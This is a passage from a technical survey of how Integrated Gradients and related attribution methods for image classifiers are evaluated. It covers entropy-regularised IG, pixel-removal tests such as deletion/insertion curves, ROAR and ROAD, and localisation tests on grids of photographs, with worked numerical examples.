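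Their remedy, Split IG, keeps only the early part of the path. It retains 90 percent of the total and improved the deletion measure by 10 to 17 percent over ordinary IG. It can also save computation. On Inception-v3 the early part covers on average 28 percent of the path, so 56 steps give the same spacing as 200 steps over the whole path, though finding the cut takes some extra forward passes.

The choice of output to explain also matters. Miglani and colleagues used the logit. With the softmax probability p instead, each slope of the logit is multiplied by p(1 − p), ignoring terms for the other classes. When p is close to 1, this factor removes almost all of the contribution from the late part of the path. If p levels off at 0.6, the factor is 0.24 and much of the noise remains.

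Other methods give more weight to the part of the path where the output changes, or use a different path. In an example from *Integrated Decision Gradients* (2023), the gradients at α = 0.02 alone appear to give an excellent explanation, but this is a judgement by eye, which the randomisation experiments showed to be unreliable. Zhuo and Ge designed the path of IG² partly to avoid the part where the output barely changes.

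One argument for keeping the late part of the path is that the slopes near the photograph describe how the network treats the image the user has. Split IG explains how the network came to recognise the version at α = 0.28, which is much paler or darker. The late slopes are a noisy account of the total rise, but they may be accurate about small changes to the photograph.

### Entropy-regularised Integrated Gradients

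Myana and colleagues try to suppress this noise without cutting the path. Their method, entropy-regularised IG (ERIG), starts with the change in output at each step, ΔFₖ, and divides it among the pixels. Ordinary IG in effect gives each pixel a part proportional to its slope times its input multiplier. ERIG gives it the weight

wᵢ = exp(gᵢ²/τ) / Σⱼ exp(gⱼ²/τ)

where gᵢ is the slope for pixel value i at that step and τ is a constant called the temperature. The score of the pixel is the sum of wᵢΔFₖ over all steps. At τ = 3, two pixels with slopes of 3 and 1 receive 93 and 7 percent of the change. At τ = 30 they receive 57 and 43 percent. Myana and colleagues derive the formula by requiring a minimum average of gᵢ² under the weights and then choosing the most even weights that meet it. Evenness here means entropy, hence the name.

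The weights at each step are positive and add up to 1, so no pixel can receive more than the whole change at that step. Where the output is flat, ΔFₖ is close to zero and so is every pixel's share. Large positive and negative scores therefore can't build up there as they do in IG. In the four-pixel example, if the output rises steadily by 1 over the late part, the absolute values of the ERIG scores from that part add up to 1 instead of 23.

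The scores also add up to F(x) − F(x′) for any number of steps, because the changes in output do. But unlike IG, ERIG violates the axiom that a feature which never affects the output must score zero. For example, the function F = 3x₁ ignores x₂, so the slopes are 3 and 0. At τ = 3 the weights are 0.953 and 0.047, so a rise of 3 in the output gives x₁ a score of 2.86 and x₂ a score of 0.14, where IG gives 3 and 0. ERIG also has no input multiplier, so a black pixel can have a nonzero score. Since the weights are all positive, pixels that raise the output at a given step get scores of the same sign as pixels that lower it.

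Myana and colleagues support the method with a bound on how much the map can change when the image changes slightly. The bound has two terms. The first comes from the change in the network's output along the path and does not depend on the temperature τ. The second comes from the shifting of weights between pixels and shrinks in proportion to 1/τ. A very high temperature would make the second term negligible, but it would also give every pixel nearly the same score. They chose τ = 3 by experiment.

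To measure stability, they made 50 random changes to each of 100 ImageNet images and recorded the largest effect on the map, using 200 steps. Their measures included max sensitivity, which is the size of the change in the map, and relative input stability (RIS), which is the relative change in the map divided by the relative change in the image. Lower is better for both. The last two columns show IG's value divided by ERIG's.

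| Network | RIS, IG | RIS, ERIG | Improvement in RIS | Improvement in max sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 30.3 | 1.07 | 28 | 8,000 |
| EfficientNet | 18.8 | 1.27 | 15 | 5,200 |
| MobileNetV4 | 23.1 | 2.20 | 11 | 9,000 |
| ViT-Base | 20.6 | 4.95 | 4 | 1,600 |
| EVA-02 | 134 | 1.60 | 84 | 9,800 |
| DeiT3 | 42.1 | 0.76 | 56 | 16,000 |

The abstract claims an improvement over IG of up to four orders of magnitude, but this holds only for measures that do not correct for the size of the scores. Dividing every IG score by 1,000 would improve max sensitivity a thousandfold without changing how the map looks. ERIG's scores are much smaller than IG's. On ResNet-101, the published figures imply scores roughly 280 times smaller, which accounts for most of the factor of 8,000.

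The choice of measure can reverse a ranking. On ResNet-101, SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of an image, is five times as stable as IG by max sensitivity but only a third as stable by RIS. RIS is the fairer measure, and by it ERIG still improves on IG by a factor of 4 to 84. ERIG's advantage over the best competitor is smaller. On ViT-Base, its RIS is 4.9, against 7.1 for Blur IG. Myana and colleagues report that the advantage in stability persists when they choose the changes adversarially.

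### An unstable method or an unstable network?

Ghorbani and colleagues trace the fragility they found to instability in the network rather than to the attribution methods. The plain gradient measures slopes at one image, so if the slopes differ at a nearly identical image, a correct map must differ too. The network's predictions can still be steady, because the changes to an image that most alter its map are often not the ones that most alter the class score.

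This defence is complete for the plain gradient but only partial for IG. For min(x₁, x₂), a tiny change in the input can make IG move all the credit from one feature to the other, while the Shapley–Shubik scores barely change. The jump therefore depends on IG's choice of path as well as on the function. The saturation results support this, since the late part of the path adds instability to the map but accounts for only a tenth of the rise.

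Smoothing the network reduces the network's contribution. Kokhlikyan and colleagues replaced ReLU with its rounded version, softplus, and max-pooling with a smooth substitute. The scores then predicted the effect of changes to the input much better. However, as with removing the biases, the resulting maps describe a modified network.

Stability alone is not enough to decide which map to trust. An edge detector gives almost the same picture after a small change to the image, even though it does not use the network at all. Random noise passes a test that requires the map to change with the weights, but fails one that requires it to stay similar after a small change to the image. A map that gives every pixel an equal share of the output is useless, even though it is about as stable as the output itself.

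An experiment can separate the two explanations in a particular case. For the truck whose highest scores moved to the cloud, one could cover the cloud in both the original and the altered photograph and measure how the class score changes. If the score changes only in the altered photograph, the network's behaviour has changed and the new map correctly shows it. If the score changes in neither, the map is wrong.

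## Tests that remove pixels

One way to check an attribution map is to delete the highest-scoring pixels and see whether the network's confidence falls. Sundararajan and colleagues considered this test when they developed Integrated Gradients (IG) but did not trust it. A photograph with altered pixels may resemble nothing in the training data, so the class score can fall simply because the picture is strange. They worried less about linear models, which are too simple for a missing feature to cause odd interactions. Because they could not separate the effects of unusual images from faults in the map, they relied on axioms instead. Other researchers tried to repair the test, and papers from 2026 still use it to rank attribution methods.

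### Deletion and insertion curves

*RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) defined the two versions that most later work uses. The deletion test replaces pixels with a constant colour, starting with the highest scores, and runs the network after each batch of replacements. The result is the area under the curve of class probability against the share of deleted pixels. A good map should make the probability fall quickly, so a smaller area is better. The insertion test starts from a heavily blurred copy of the photograph and restores the original pixels in the same order, so a larger area is better.

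Suppose a program works in batches of 20 percent and records these probabilities:

| Share of pixels changed | Probability after deletion | Probability after insertion |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.9 | 0.0 |
| 20% | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 40% | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| 60% | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| 80% | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 100% | 0.0 | 0.9 |

The area between two neighbouring points is the average of their probabilities times the width of the interval, 0.2. The deletion score is 0.2 × (0.70 + 0.35 + 0.15 + 0.10 + 0.05) = 0.27, and the insertion score is 0.2 × (0.20 + 0.55 + 0.75 + 0.85 + 0.90) = 0.65.

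DiffID is the insertion score minus the deletion score, here 0.65 − 0.27 = 0.38. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* uses it on the grounds that the subtraction cancels the bias from altering the images. If that bias lowered both scores by 0.05, DiffID would indeed stay the same. But the bias may affect the two scores differently, because the images are altered in different ways. After the first batch, four fifths of the deletion image is still the original photograph and the rest is a constant colour, while four fifths of the insertion image is blurred.

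The area under the curve also doesn't show the curve's shape. *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* (2022) interprets a deletion score of 0.27 for a photograph of an albatross to mean that about 27 percent of the pixels must be removed before the network completely stops recognizing the bird. That is exact only if the probability stays at 1 and then drops abruptly to 0. The curve in the table has the same area, but its probability is still 0.2 after 40 percent of the pixels have been removed.

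Petsiuk and colleagues filled the missing pixels differently in each test. When restoring pixels, they started from a blurred canvas, because an oval region restored on a plain canvas would have a sharp outline and the network might classify it as a balloon. For deletion they found blur too weak, because a good classifier can infer the contents of a small blurred patch from its surroundings, so they used a constant colour.

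### Specks and holes

Deleting the top 5 percent of an IG map of a 224 by 224 image removes about 2,500 pixels, many of them isolated, and covers the photograph in specks. The same share of a 49-cell Grad-CAM map is two or three cells, so deleting it leaves two or three solid holes.

The difference begins at the first layer. A ResNet computes its first activations from windows of 7 by 7 pixels. If the deleted pixels are scattered at random, a window escapes with a probability of 0.95⁴⁹, or about 8 percent, so 92 percent of the windows contain at least one speck. Two or three square holes of 32 by 32 pixels touch only 6 to 9 percent of the windows. (The top pixels of a real IG map are partly clustered, so they would affect fewer than 92 percent.)

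Specks hide much less of the picture than large holes do, however, because a missing pixel usually resembles its neighbours, while the middle of a large hole can't be inferred from what surrounds it. Solid deletion hides a few parts of the input completely and leaves most of it unchanged. Scattered deletion disturbs almost the whole input, so the fall in confidence that follows may be mostly a reaction to the specks. Petsiuk and colleagues avoided independent single-pixel masks in their own attribution method for this reason, warning that with such masks slight changes in pixel values can cause large swings in the network's confidence.

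Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, had already used a test that replaces regions of 9 by 9 pixels with random values. Each region covers 0.157 percent of the image, so a hundred replacements alter about 16 percent of it. To test an IG map this way, one can add up the scores within each region and replace the regions in order of their totals.

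This reduces the speckle, but the test still treats IG and Grad-CAM differently. About 13 such patches fit into one Grad-CAM cell, so Grad-CAM's top patches still merge into a solid hole, while IG's may lie far apart. Patches of 32 by 32 pixels would make the holes similar, but the test would then miss all the detail that distinguishes an IG map. Any patch size also assumes how large the important features are, so Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, deleted single pixels instead. Their images were only 32 by 32 pixels, so one pixel covered about 0.1 percent of the picture, not much less than one of Samek's patches.

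### Retraining the network after removal

If images with deleted pixels confuse a network because it has never seen any, one remedy is to train it on such images. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) does this in a test called ROAR, for "remove and retrain". The researchers compute a map for every training and test image, replace the top 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 percent of the pixels with the average colour, and train a new ResNet-50 from scratch on the altered images. If the new network is still accurate, the deleted pixels can't have held much that it needed, so lower accuracy means a better map.

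When Hooker and colleagues deleted a random 90 percent of the pixels in ImageNet photographs, the original network's accuracy fell from 76.7 to 0.5 percent. A network retrained on such pictures reached 63.5 percent, so the remaining tenth of the pixels still held enough information to recognise most objects. Most of the original network's drop in accuracy came from being tested on images unlike those it was trained on.

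IG did worse than this random deletion. The table shows ImageNet accuracy after retraining with the top 90 percent removed.

| How the pixels were ranked | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| At random | 63.5% |
| Edge filter that ignores the network | 65.9% |
| Plain gradient | 66.8% |
| IG | 68.2% |
| Guided backpropagation | 70.4% |
| IG averaged over 15 noisy copies | 69.8% |
| IG squared, then averaged over 15 noisy copies | 29.4% |
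| Variance of IG over 15 noisy copies | 25.3% |

IG did worse than the random ranking at every level of removal, and also on two other image sets, one of birds and one of food. But two methods built from the same IG scores did far better than random.

The signs of the scores explain part of IG's result. After 90 percent of the pixels are removed, the remaining tenth have the most negative scores, and these pixels can lie on the object too. They may give a retrained network more information than a random tenth would. When Hooker and colleagues squared the scores before ranking them, so that strongly negative pixels also counted as important, the plain gradient, guided backpropagation and IG all did slightly better than random. The headline result therefore applies to IG with signed scores. Hooker and colleagues also used only 25 steps to compute IG, which is few for ImageNet, although this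 probably affects the order of the pixels less than their scores.

A more basic problem is that ROAR scores a map of one network by the accuracy of another. Suppose a network recognises horses by a watermark that appears on every horse photograph, and IG correctly marks the watermark. Once the watermark is removed, the new network learns to recognise the horse itself, so accuracy stays high and ROAR gives the correct map a bad score. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that redundant information can have this effect. They expect accuracy to drop sharply once the last copy of the information is removed, and they demonstrate such a drop on artificial data in which 4 of 16 features are informative. With the features ranked in the worst possible order, accuracy after retraining held steady until 75 percent of them had been removed. Without retraining, accuracy fell almost at once, so the ordinary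 deletion test gave a good score to an entirely wrong ranking.

ROAR also takes far more computation than producing the maps. Hooker and colleagues tested 18 rankings at five levels on three image collections, first deleting the top pixels and then, in a companion test, keeping only those pixels. This required 540 altered data sets and, with five networks trained on each, 2,700 training runs. A single IG curve on ImageNet takes 25 training runs. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) compares eight methods with three runs per level, or 120 networks, and uses only the small images of CIFAR-10 because ImageNet would have taken too long.

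### What the shape of the mask gives away

Retraining also lets the new network learn from the pattern of deleted pixels. Suppose the task is to say whether an object is on the left or the right of a picture, and a correct map marks the object. Deleting it leaves a grey patch on the left or the right, so the retrained network can still give the correct answer every time. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, call this class information leakage and describe it with an identity from information theory:

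I(x′; C) = I(C; x′ | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | x′)

C is the class, M is the mask that records which pixels were removed, and x′ is the altered image. I(a; b) is the mutual information of a and b, or how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. The left side largely determines how accurate a retrained network can be. On the right, I(C; x′ | M) is the information in the surviving pixel values, which the test is meant to measure, and I(C; M) is the information in the mask's shape. The subtracted term is the information about the class that the mask would add once the altered image is known. With a constant filling colour, the mask is visible in the image, so this term is close to zero and almost nothing offsets the information in the mask's shape.

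To find out how much a shape can reveal, Rong and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on nothing but the black-and-white masks from CIFAR-10. With masks from a noise-averaged version of IG, it identified the class almost 80 percent of the time, against 85 percent for a network that saw the complete photographs. A mask that traces the outline of a bird is a picture of a bird. This counts against fine maps in particular, because a few coarse cells can hardly draw an outline, although their position may still give something away. (Rong and colleagues did not test coarse maps.)

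Their correction makes deleted pixels hard to spot by replacing each one with a weighted average of its eight neighbours, plus a little noise. The four neighbours that share a side with the pixel each have a weight of 1/6, and the four diagonal ones each have a weight of 1/12. Where neighbouring pixels are both missing, a program solves their equations together. The replacement values are plausible because adjacent pixels are very similar, with a correlation of 0.89 on CIFAR-10.

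The new filling made the test much more consistent. The test can delete the highest-scoring pixels first, in which case a good method should make accuracy fall sharply, or the lowest-scoring first, in which case accuracy should fall slowly. With a constant colour, the two orders gave unrelated rankings of eight attribution methods (rank correlation −0.01). With the new filling, the correlation rose to 0.61. Results with and without retraining also agreed more closely, with correlations of 0.84 and 0.94 for the two orders, up from 0.15 and 0.09. Rong and colleagues therefore dropped the retraining and called the new test ROAD, for "remove and debias". Evaluating one method took 33 seconds with ROAD and 65 minutes with ROAR.

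The correction also changed the ranking of the methods. Rong and colleagues compared four versions of IG on CIFAR-10, deleting the highest-scoring pixels first. When they filled the gaps with a constant colour, plain IG came first and the noise-averaged version last. The new filling alone was enough to move the noise-averaged version to first place, followed by plain IG, the squared version and the variance version. Hooker and colleagues had found the squared and variance versions far ahead of the rest, but they used larger photographs, which may account for some of the difference.

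### Why solid masks score well

Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, measured the effect of a mask's shape directly, with two rankings that know nothing about any network. One deletes random single pixels and the other deletes a single random rectangle of the same total area. They retrained a ResNet-50 on photographs of 200 bird species:

| Share deleted | Random pixels | Random rectangle |
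|---|---|---|
| 10% | 75.6% | 65.9% |
| 30% | 72.7% | 43.8% |
| 50% | 71.0% | 28.2% |
| 70% | 67.7% | 17.1% |
| 90% | 62.0% | 5.3% |

The random rectangle scores much better under ROAR than the random pixels, though neither contains any information about the network. The difference comes entirely from the shape of the removed area. A retrained network learns to classify images with scattered pixels missing, but it can't recover a bird's head covered by a rectangle.

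Slightly blurring real maps has a similar effect. Song and colleagues blurred the maps of several methods, including IG, over about one pixel and repeated the test on three image collections. In 76 of 81 comparisons, accuracy after retraining fell, which counts as an improvement. ROAD showed the same bias in 78 of 81. It fills in small specks of removed pixels convincingly but can only smear colour across a large hole. Grad-CAM showed no clear pattern because its maps are already smooth. Before any blurring, the smoothness of the masks accounted for 82 to 95 percent of the variation in ROAR accuracy between methods.

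Song and colleagues argue that blurring can't add information about the network, because the blur uses only the finished map. This follows from the data processing inequality. But some of the improvement may still be real, since removing noise from a measurement can bring it closer to the truth without adding information. The random rectangle is the stronger evidence, because it contains no signal that smoothing could have revealed.

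Grad-CAM's good ROAR results may be due in part to the smoothness of its maps. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* reports that Grad-CAM did far better than most methods on CIFAR-10, and that IG did poorly despite satisfying its axioms. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) reports similar results. When pixels were removed in the order IG ranked them, accuracy did not drop until 70 percent were gone. Grad-CAM did slightly better than InputIBA, the paper's own pixel-level method. The researchers suspected that smoothness explained the difference, and smoothing the InputIBA maps closed the gap.

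### Scores that disagree

If removal scores all measured faithfulness, meaning how well a map reflects what the network used, they should broadly agree. Tomsett and colleagues tested this on a small CIFAR-10 network with four attribution methods and an edge detector. IG was not among them, but the gradient multiplied by the input was, which is IG with a zero baseline and a single step. Their main score was the average fall in the output over the first L deletions:

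AOPC = (1/(L + 1)) × Σₖ₌₁ᴸ [f(x) − f(x⁽ᵏ⁾)]

Here x⁽ᵏ⁾ is the image after k deletions. For the deletion column in the earlier example, the falls are 0.4, 0.7, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.9. They add up to 3.6, so the score is 3.6/6 = 0.6.

When Tomsett and colleagues deleted the highest-scoring pixels first and replaced them with the average colour, gradient times input performed best. When they used random colours instead, SHAP performed best. When they deleted the lowest-scoring pixels first, the edge detector and a method called deep Taylor decomposition performed best, and gradient times input came last. An edge detector gives low scores to plain areas such as sky, and replacing sky with an average colour removes little from the picture, so the edge detector can win this test without using the network.

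The rankings of the methods also varied from image to image. Krippendorff's alpha, which measures agreement, is 1 if the methods rank in the same order on every image and 0 if the orders agree no better than chance. The highest value was 0.48, or 0.37 without the edge detector, and researchers often regard anything below 0.65 as unreliable. A method that ranks first on average over 10,000 images may therefore produce the worst map for the one image a user cares about. Tomsett and colleagues studied a single network and present their results as an illustration of what can go wrong.

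The disagreement persists on large networks. Myana and colleagues report these ImageNet results for ResNet-101:

| Method | Insertion (higher is better) | AIC (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| IG | 0.395 | 0.684 | 0.388 |
| IDGI | 0.492 | 0.657 | 0.321 |
| ERIG | 0.489 | 0.661 | 0.327 |
| Blur IG | 0.310 | 0.635 | 0.430 |
| Guided IG | 0.381 | 0.550 | 0.577 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.183 | 0.401 | 0.514 |

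IG has the best AIC of the six methods but comes third on insertion, well behind IDGI, and third on deletion.

The accuracy information curve (AIC), a measure from *XRAI* (2019), restores the top-scored pixels of a blurred image, as the insertion test does. Its vertical axis shows the share of images that the network classifies correctly, whereas insertion uses the probability of the class. Its horizontal axis shows how much information the partly restored image contains. *Looking deeper into interpretable deep learning in neuroimaging* (2023) explains that this can be estimated by the image's compressed file size as a fraction of the original's. A program groups the images by information level, computes the accuracy in each group, and takes the area under the resulting curve. Myana and colleagues instead measure information by structural similarity to the original.

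A map can score well on AIC but only moderately on insertion. If the restored pixels raise the right class to a probability of 0.4 while every other class stays below 0.1, that counts as a full success under AIC but adds only 0.4 under insertion. The choice of horizontal axis also affects the scores. When the axis measures information by file size, a hundred scattered pixels take up more of it than a solid block of a hundred, because scattered pixels are harder to compress.

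IG came first on AIC on only one of the six networks that Myana and colleagues tested, and third or fourth on the other five. Other methods have equally uneven records. On MobileNetV4, Guided IG came second on insertion and last on deletion. In *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution*, a different method comes first on each of DiffID, insertion and deletion, even with the same ResNet-18 and photographs of pets. Rankings also depend on the data. With a ResNet-18, IG² beats IG on ImageNet, with a DiffID of 0.182 against 0.159, but loses on photographs of flowers, with 0.019 against 0.177.

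### What a poor removal score says about IG

IG can have exact scores and still do badly when a test deletes only a few features. Take the function

F = min(1, x₁ + x₂) + 0.3x₃

with a baseline of zero and all three features equal to 1. The output is 1.3, and the IG scores are 0.5, 0.5 and 0.3. Deleting x₁ changes nothing, because x₂ alone keeps the first term at 1, while deleting x₃ lowers the output by 0.3. After one deletion, a ranking that starts with x₃ looks better than IG's. After two deletions, IG's ranking has brought the output down to 0.3 and the rival, which has deleted x₃ and x₁, is still at 1. The verdict depends on where the test stops, although the scores are the same throughout. Photographs are full of such redundancy, as the networks that managed with a tenth of the pixels demonstrate.

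Removal tests also use only the order of the scores, so they don't test IG's main guarantee, completeness, which concerns the scores' values. For example, multiplying the highest score by ten would break completeness but would not change any of the curves.

A poor deletion score shows only that painting over IG's top pixels in a particular colour is an inefficient way to change this network's prediction. A user who wants to do that would do better with another ranking. The evidence is strongest when the other method also produces a pixel-level map and both are tested on the same network with the same fill. IDGI and IG were compared this way on ResNet-101, and IDGI had the better (lower) deletion score, 0.321 against 0.388, though one map may still be more scattered than the other.

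Comparing IG with a coarse map requires a separate control for each, with random pixels for IG and random blocks for Grad-CAM. On the bird photographs, deleting half the pixels at random left accuracy at 71 percent, while deleting a random rectangle of the same area left it at 28 percent. If an IG map left 65 percent and a Grad-CAM map 40 percent, ROAR would rank Grad-CAM well ahead, even though the IG map did better than random pixels and the Grad-CAM map did worse than a random rectangle.

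## Tests in which the right region is known

A localisation test measures how much of the attribution falls in the region where it ought to be, so the researcher has to know that region in advance. The test leaves the image intact. Removal tests instead evaluate a map by how the network responds to a damaged image, and the damage can distort the result.

### Boxes around objects

Most localisation tests use regions marked by people, such as the rectangles, called bounding boxes, that annotators have drawn around objects in many photograph collections. A pointing test counts a hit when the highest-scoring pixel for "dog" lies inside the dog's box. Another test divides the sum of the positive scores inside the box by the sum of all positive scores in the image. If the positive scores total 60 inside the box and 40 outside it, the result is 0.6. A map that gives every pixel the same positive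 score would also get 0.6 if the box filled 60 percent of the photograph, so the result means little without the size of the box.

These tests favour coarse maps because the labels mark objects, and nobody knows which pixels a network used to recognise them. A 7 by 7 Grad-CAM map that covers a dog with one soft patch can get close to the maximum score. An Integrated Gradients (IG) map that picks out the ears and nose gets no credit for the extra detail, and its score falls with every positive pixel scattered over the grass.

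The box can also mark the wrong region. A network may recognise a boat partly by the water around it, in which case a correct map marks the water and gets a lower score. Cui and Fan point out that these tests assume that people recognise things in the best way and that the network has learned to do the same. A map may therefore miss the object because of a fault in either the method or the network.

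Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) add in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* that agreement with human judgement shows only that a map is plausible. They imagine a network that detects cancer in X-rays partly from a timestamp that a specialised cancer centre prints in the corner of its images. A faithful map would mark the timestamp, but a test based on a doctor's outline of the tumour would count that as an error.

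Researchers still use object regions to compare methods. Myana and colleagues report that their entropy-regularised variant of IG localises objects about 24 percent better on average than the next-best method, while its average lead on removal scores is 0.44 percent. The localisation gain means that more of the attribution falls on the object, but whether that makes the map more accurate depends on how much the network relied on the object.

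Cui and Fan would judge a map by its completeness error instead of by object regions. This avoids any assumption about objects, but it can't distinguish between the path methods, because they all satisfy completeness.

### Four photographs in a grid

A researcher who assembles an image knows more about it than an annotator does. In *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022) built on the Grid Pointing Game, a test that joins photographs of different classes into one image. They used VGG11 and an 18-layer ResNet. Rao and colleagues later extended the study to seven networks, with VGG19 and a 152-layer ResNet as the main examples.

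They selected ImageNet photographs that the network classified with at least 99 percent confidence and arranged four of them in a 2 by 2 grid of 448 by 448 pixels. They then computed a map for the class of one photograph, the target. The localisation score of cell i is

Lᵢ = (sum of the positive scores in cell i) / (sum of the positive scores in all four cells)

If the positive scores in the four cells total 30, 10, 5 and 5 respectively, and the first cell is the target, the map's score is 30/50 = 0.6. A perfect map scores 1. A uniform map scores 0.25, because the cells are all the same size. The researchers computed 2,000 maps per method in each version of the test.

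The grid reduces the problem of background but does not remove it. The network's convolutional layers process the whole grid, and the class score combines evidence from every position, so all four photographs can affect the score. In one grid, two cells showed dogs of different breeds. The network had classified each dog correctly when it was shown alone, but in the grid, features of the second dog also affected the score for the first breed. A map for the first breed that marks both dogs may therefore be correct, although the test counts marking the second dog as an error.

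### Comparing methods at the same layer

IG applied at the pixels did badly on these grids, with positive scores nearly as likely to fall outside the target cell as inside it. Grad-CAM applied at the last convolutional layer localised the target well.

Rao and colleagues then applied each method at the pixels, at a middle layer and at the last convolutional layer. At the last layer, IG localised the target about as well as Grad-CAM. At the pixels, Grad-CAM did very badly, and on VGG19 its median score was below the 0.25 that a uniform map would score. Across the seven networks, IG improved steadily from the pixels to the last layer, while Grad-CAM remained poor until close to the last layer.

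Grad-CAM fails at the pixels because it gives each channel one weight, and an image has only three channels (red, green and blue). The map is therefore a weighted mixture of the three colour values at each position, and it looks much the same for every class. The researchers saw it highlight edges in all four cells.

The agreement at the last layer is expected for the ResNets, because IG nearly reduces to Grad-CAM there. The VGG19 result is more informative, because that network has more nonlinear layers after its last convolutional layer.

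Grad-CAM is usually applied at a late convolutional layer, where an activation may already indicate that a dog's head is present. It only has to attribute the network's output through the remaining layers. IG at the pixels has to attribute the output through the entire network, which Rao and colleagues consider a much harder task. Grad-CAM's higher score in the usual comparison is therefore not evidence that it is more faithful.

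The size of the cells doesn't account for the difference either. Cui and Fan applied their version of IG at two depths of the object detector DETR where the activations had the same spatial resolution. Completeness errors were small at both depths, so each map accounted for the output in terms of its own layer. The deeper layer's map matched the objects better. This comparison was made by eye on a few example images, but it fits the pattern on the grids.

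### Cells that cannot matter

Rao and colleagues disconnected the cells so that attribution to some regions would certainly be wrong. The photograph in each cell passes through the convolutional layers separately and has its own copy of the final layers. The class score for the top left cell therefore depends only on that cell, and any attribution to the other cells is incorrect. Removal tests can't provide this certainty, because the grey patch that replaces the removed pixels is still an input to the network.

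The researchers also put two photographs of the same class, such as two butterflies, in the top left and bottom right cells. A map that marks everything resembling the class would then mark the second butterfly, although it had no influence on the score.

IG was nearly perfect in this test at every layer, with small losses where upsampling spread the scores across a border. Grad-CAM at the last layer marked both butterflies. The cause is the step that averages the slopes over each channel, as a small example shows. Suppose each photograph produces one activation in a channel that responds to butterflies:

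| Cell | Activation | Slope of the top left score | Grad-CAM | IG, zero baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 4 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Top right | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom left | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom right | 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The average slope is 1/4, so Grad-CAM multiplies both activations of 4 by 1/4 and gives each butterfly a score of 1. Grad-CAM's localisation score is therefore 0.5. IG multiplies each activation by its own slope and gets a localisation score of 1.

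IG's success was predictable, because IG always gives a score of zero to a feature that never affects the output. The plain gradient was also nearly perfect, despite its well-known faults. Rao and colleagues describe the test as a coarse check that any faithful method should pass. It can't show whether the scores inside the target cell are right.

Grad-CAM's error arises in an unusual kind of network. An ordinary ResNet averages each channel over the whole grid, so the gradients within a channel are equal everywhere and Grad-CAM loses nothing by averaging them. The error matters for a network that uses a pattern in one place but not in another, which Rao and colleagues suggest could happen when a network learns to rely on a fixed part of every image.

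An unfaithful method can still get a high localisation score. Some versions of layer-wise relevance propagation scored better on the connected grids than any other method, but Rao and colleagues showed how to make one of these versions fail in a disconnected network. They added a layer with two extra neurons, which collect the activations from the irrelevant cells with opposite signs. The two contributions cancel, so the output never changes. This version still assigned nearly all the credit to the irrelevant cells, because it follows only positive contributions. IG at the pixels would give the same map before and after the change, because the network still computes the same function.

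### Smoothing and cancellation

Pixel-level IG does poorly on the connected grids in large part because the test counts only positive pixels, which penalises a fine map for positive and negative details that cancel over a larger area. Suppose the target cell contains two pixels with scores of +5 and −1, another cell contains two with scores of +5 and −5, and the rest are zero. Counting only the positive pixels gives the target a score of 5/(5 + 5) = 0.5. Adding up the scores within each cell first gives 4 for the target and 0 for the other cell, so the target's score for the same map becomes 4/(4 + 0) = 1.

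At full resolution the effect can be much stronger. Suppose the pixel scores are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and their mean is 0.1 in the target cell and 0 in the other three. Adding up only the positive pixel scores gives a localisation score of 0.27, barely above the 0.25 of a uniform map. But each cell has 50,176 pixels, so the target's scores add up to about 5,018, while the standard deviation of a cell's total is only about 224. Summing all the scores within each cell first gives a localisation score of about 0.95. A pixel-level score close to 0.25 therefore does not show that IG has missed the right cell.

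Grad-CAM benefits from the same cancellation before the test begins, because it discards negative values only after adding up all the channels at each position.

Rao and colleagues smoothed IG's finished map so that neighbouring scores could cancel. They replaced each score with a weighted average over a square window, called a kernel, weighting the nearest pixels most. With a kernel 257 pixels wide, IG at the pixels scored higher on VGG19 than Grad-CAM at the last layer, even though IG explained the whole network. The kernel is wider than a 224-pixel cell, but its weights fall off with a standard deviation of 64 pixels.

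The two methods also came to succeed and fail on the same grids. The table shows the rank correlation between the localisation scores of IG at the pixels and those of Grad-CAM at the last layer.

| Kernel width in pixels | VGG19 | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|
| No smoothing | 0.30 | 0.16 |
| 9 | 0.35 | 0.19 |
| 17 | 0.47 | 0.22 |
| 33 | 0.63 | 0.32 |
| 65 | 0.74 | 0.46 |
| 129 | 0.78 | 0.48 |
| 257 | 0.72 | 0.44 |

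The correlation on VGG19 rose from 0.30 to 0.78 at a width of 129 pixels, and examples from IG and Grad-CAM looked alike. Much of the difference between their maps on this network is therefore fine detail that averages out. The agreement was weaker on the ResNet.

Smoothing takes no extra passes through the network, and Rao and colleagues found that it localised the target better than averaging IG over 15 noisy copies of the image. It did slightly worse on the disconnected grids because it spreads some attribution across the borders.

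Smoothing improved gradient times input on VGG19, but not on the ResNets or on a version of VGG19 with batch normalisation, which centres each layer's activations around zero. Rao and colleagues suggest that batch normalisation scrambles the signs of the contributions and shifts information about them into the biases, which gradient times input ignores. Smoothing improved IG on the ResNets as well as on VGG19, perhaps because IG's scores add up to the whole change in output, including the effect of the biases.

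Cancellation can hide real evidence as well as noise. The +5 and −5 in the second cell might be noise from the saturated part of the path, where large scores of opposite sign build up, or they might come from an ear that raises the class score and a muzzle that lowers it. Both cases sum to zero, so a user who wants to know about the ear needs the fine map.

### Regions that people can check

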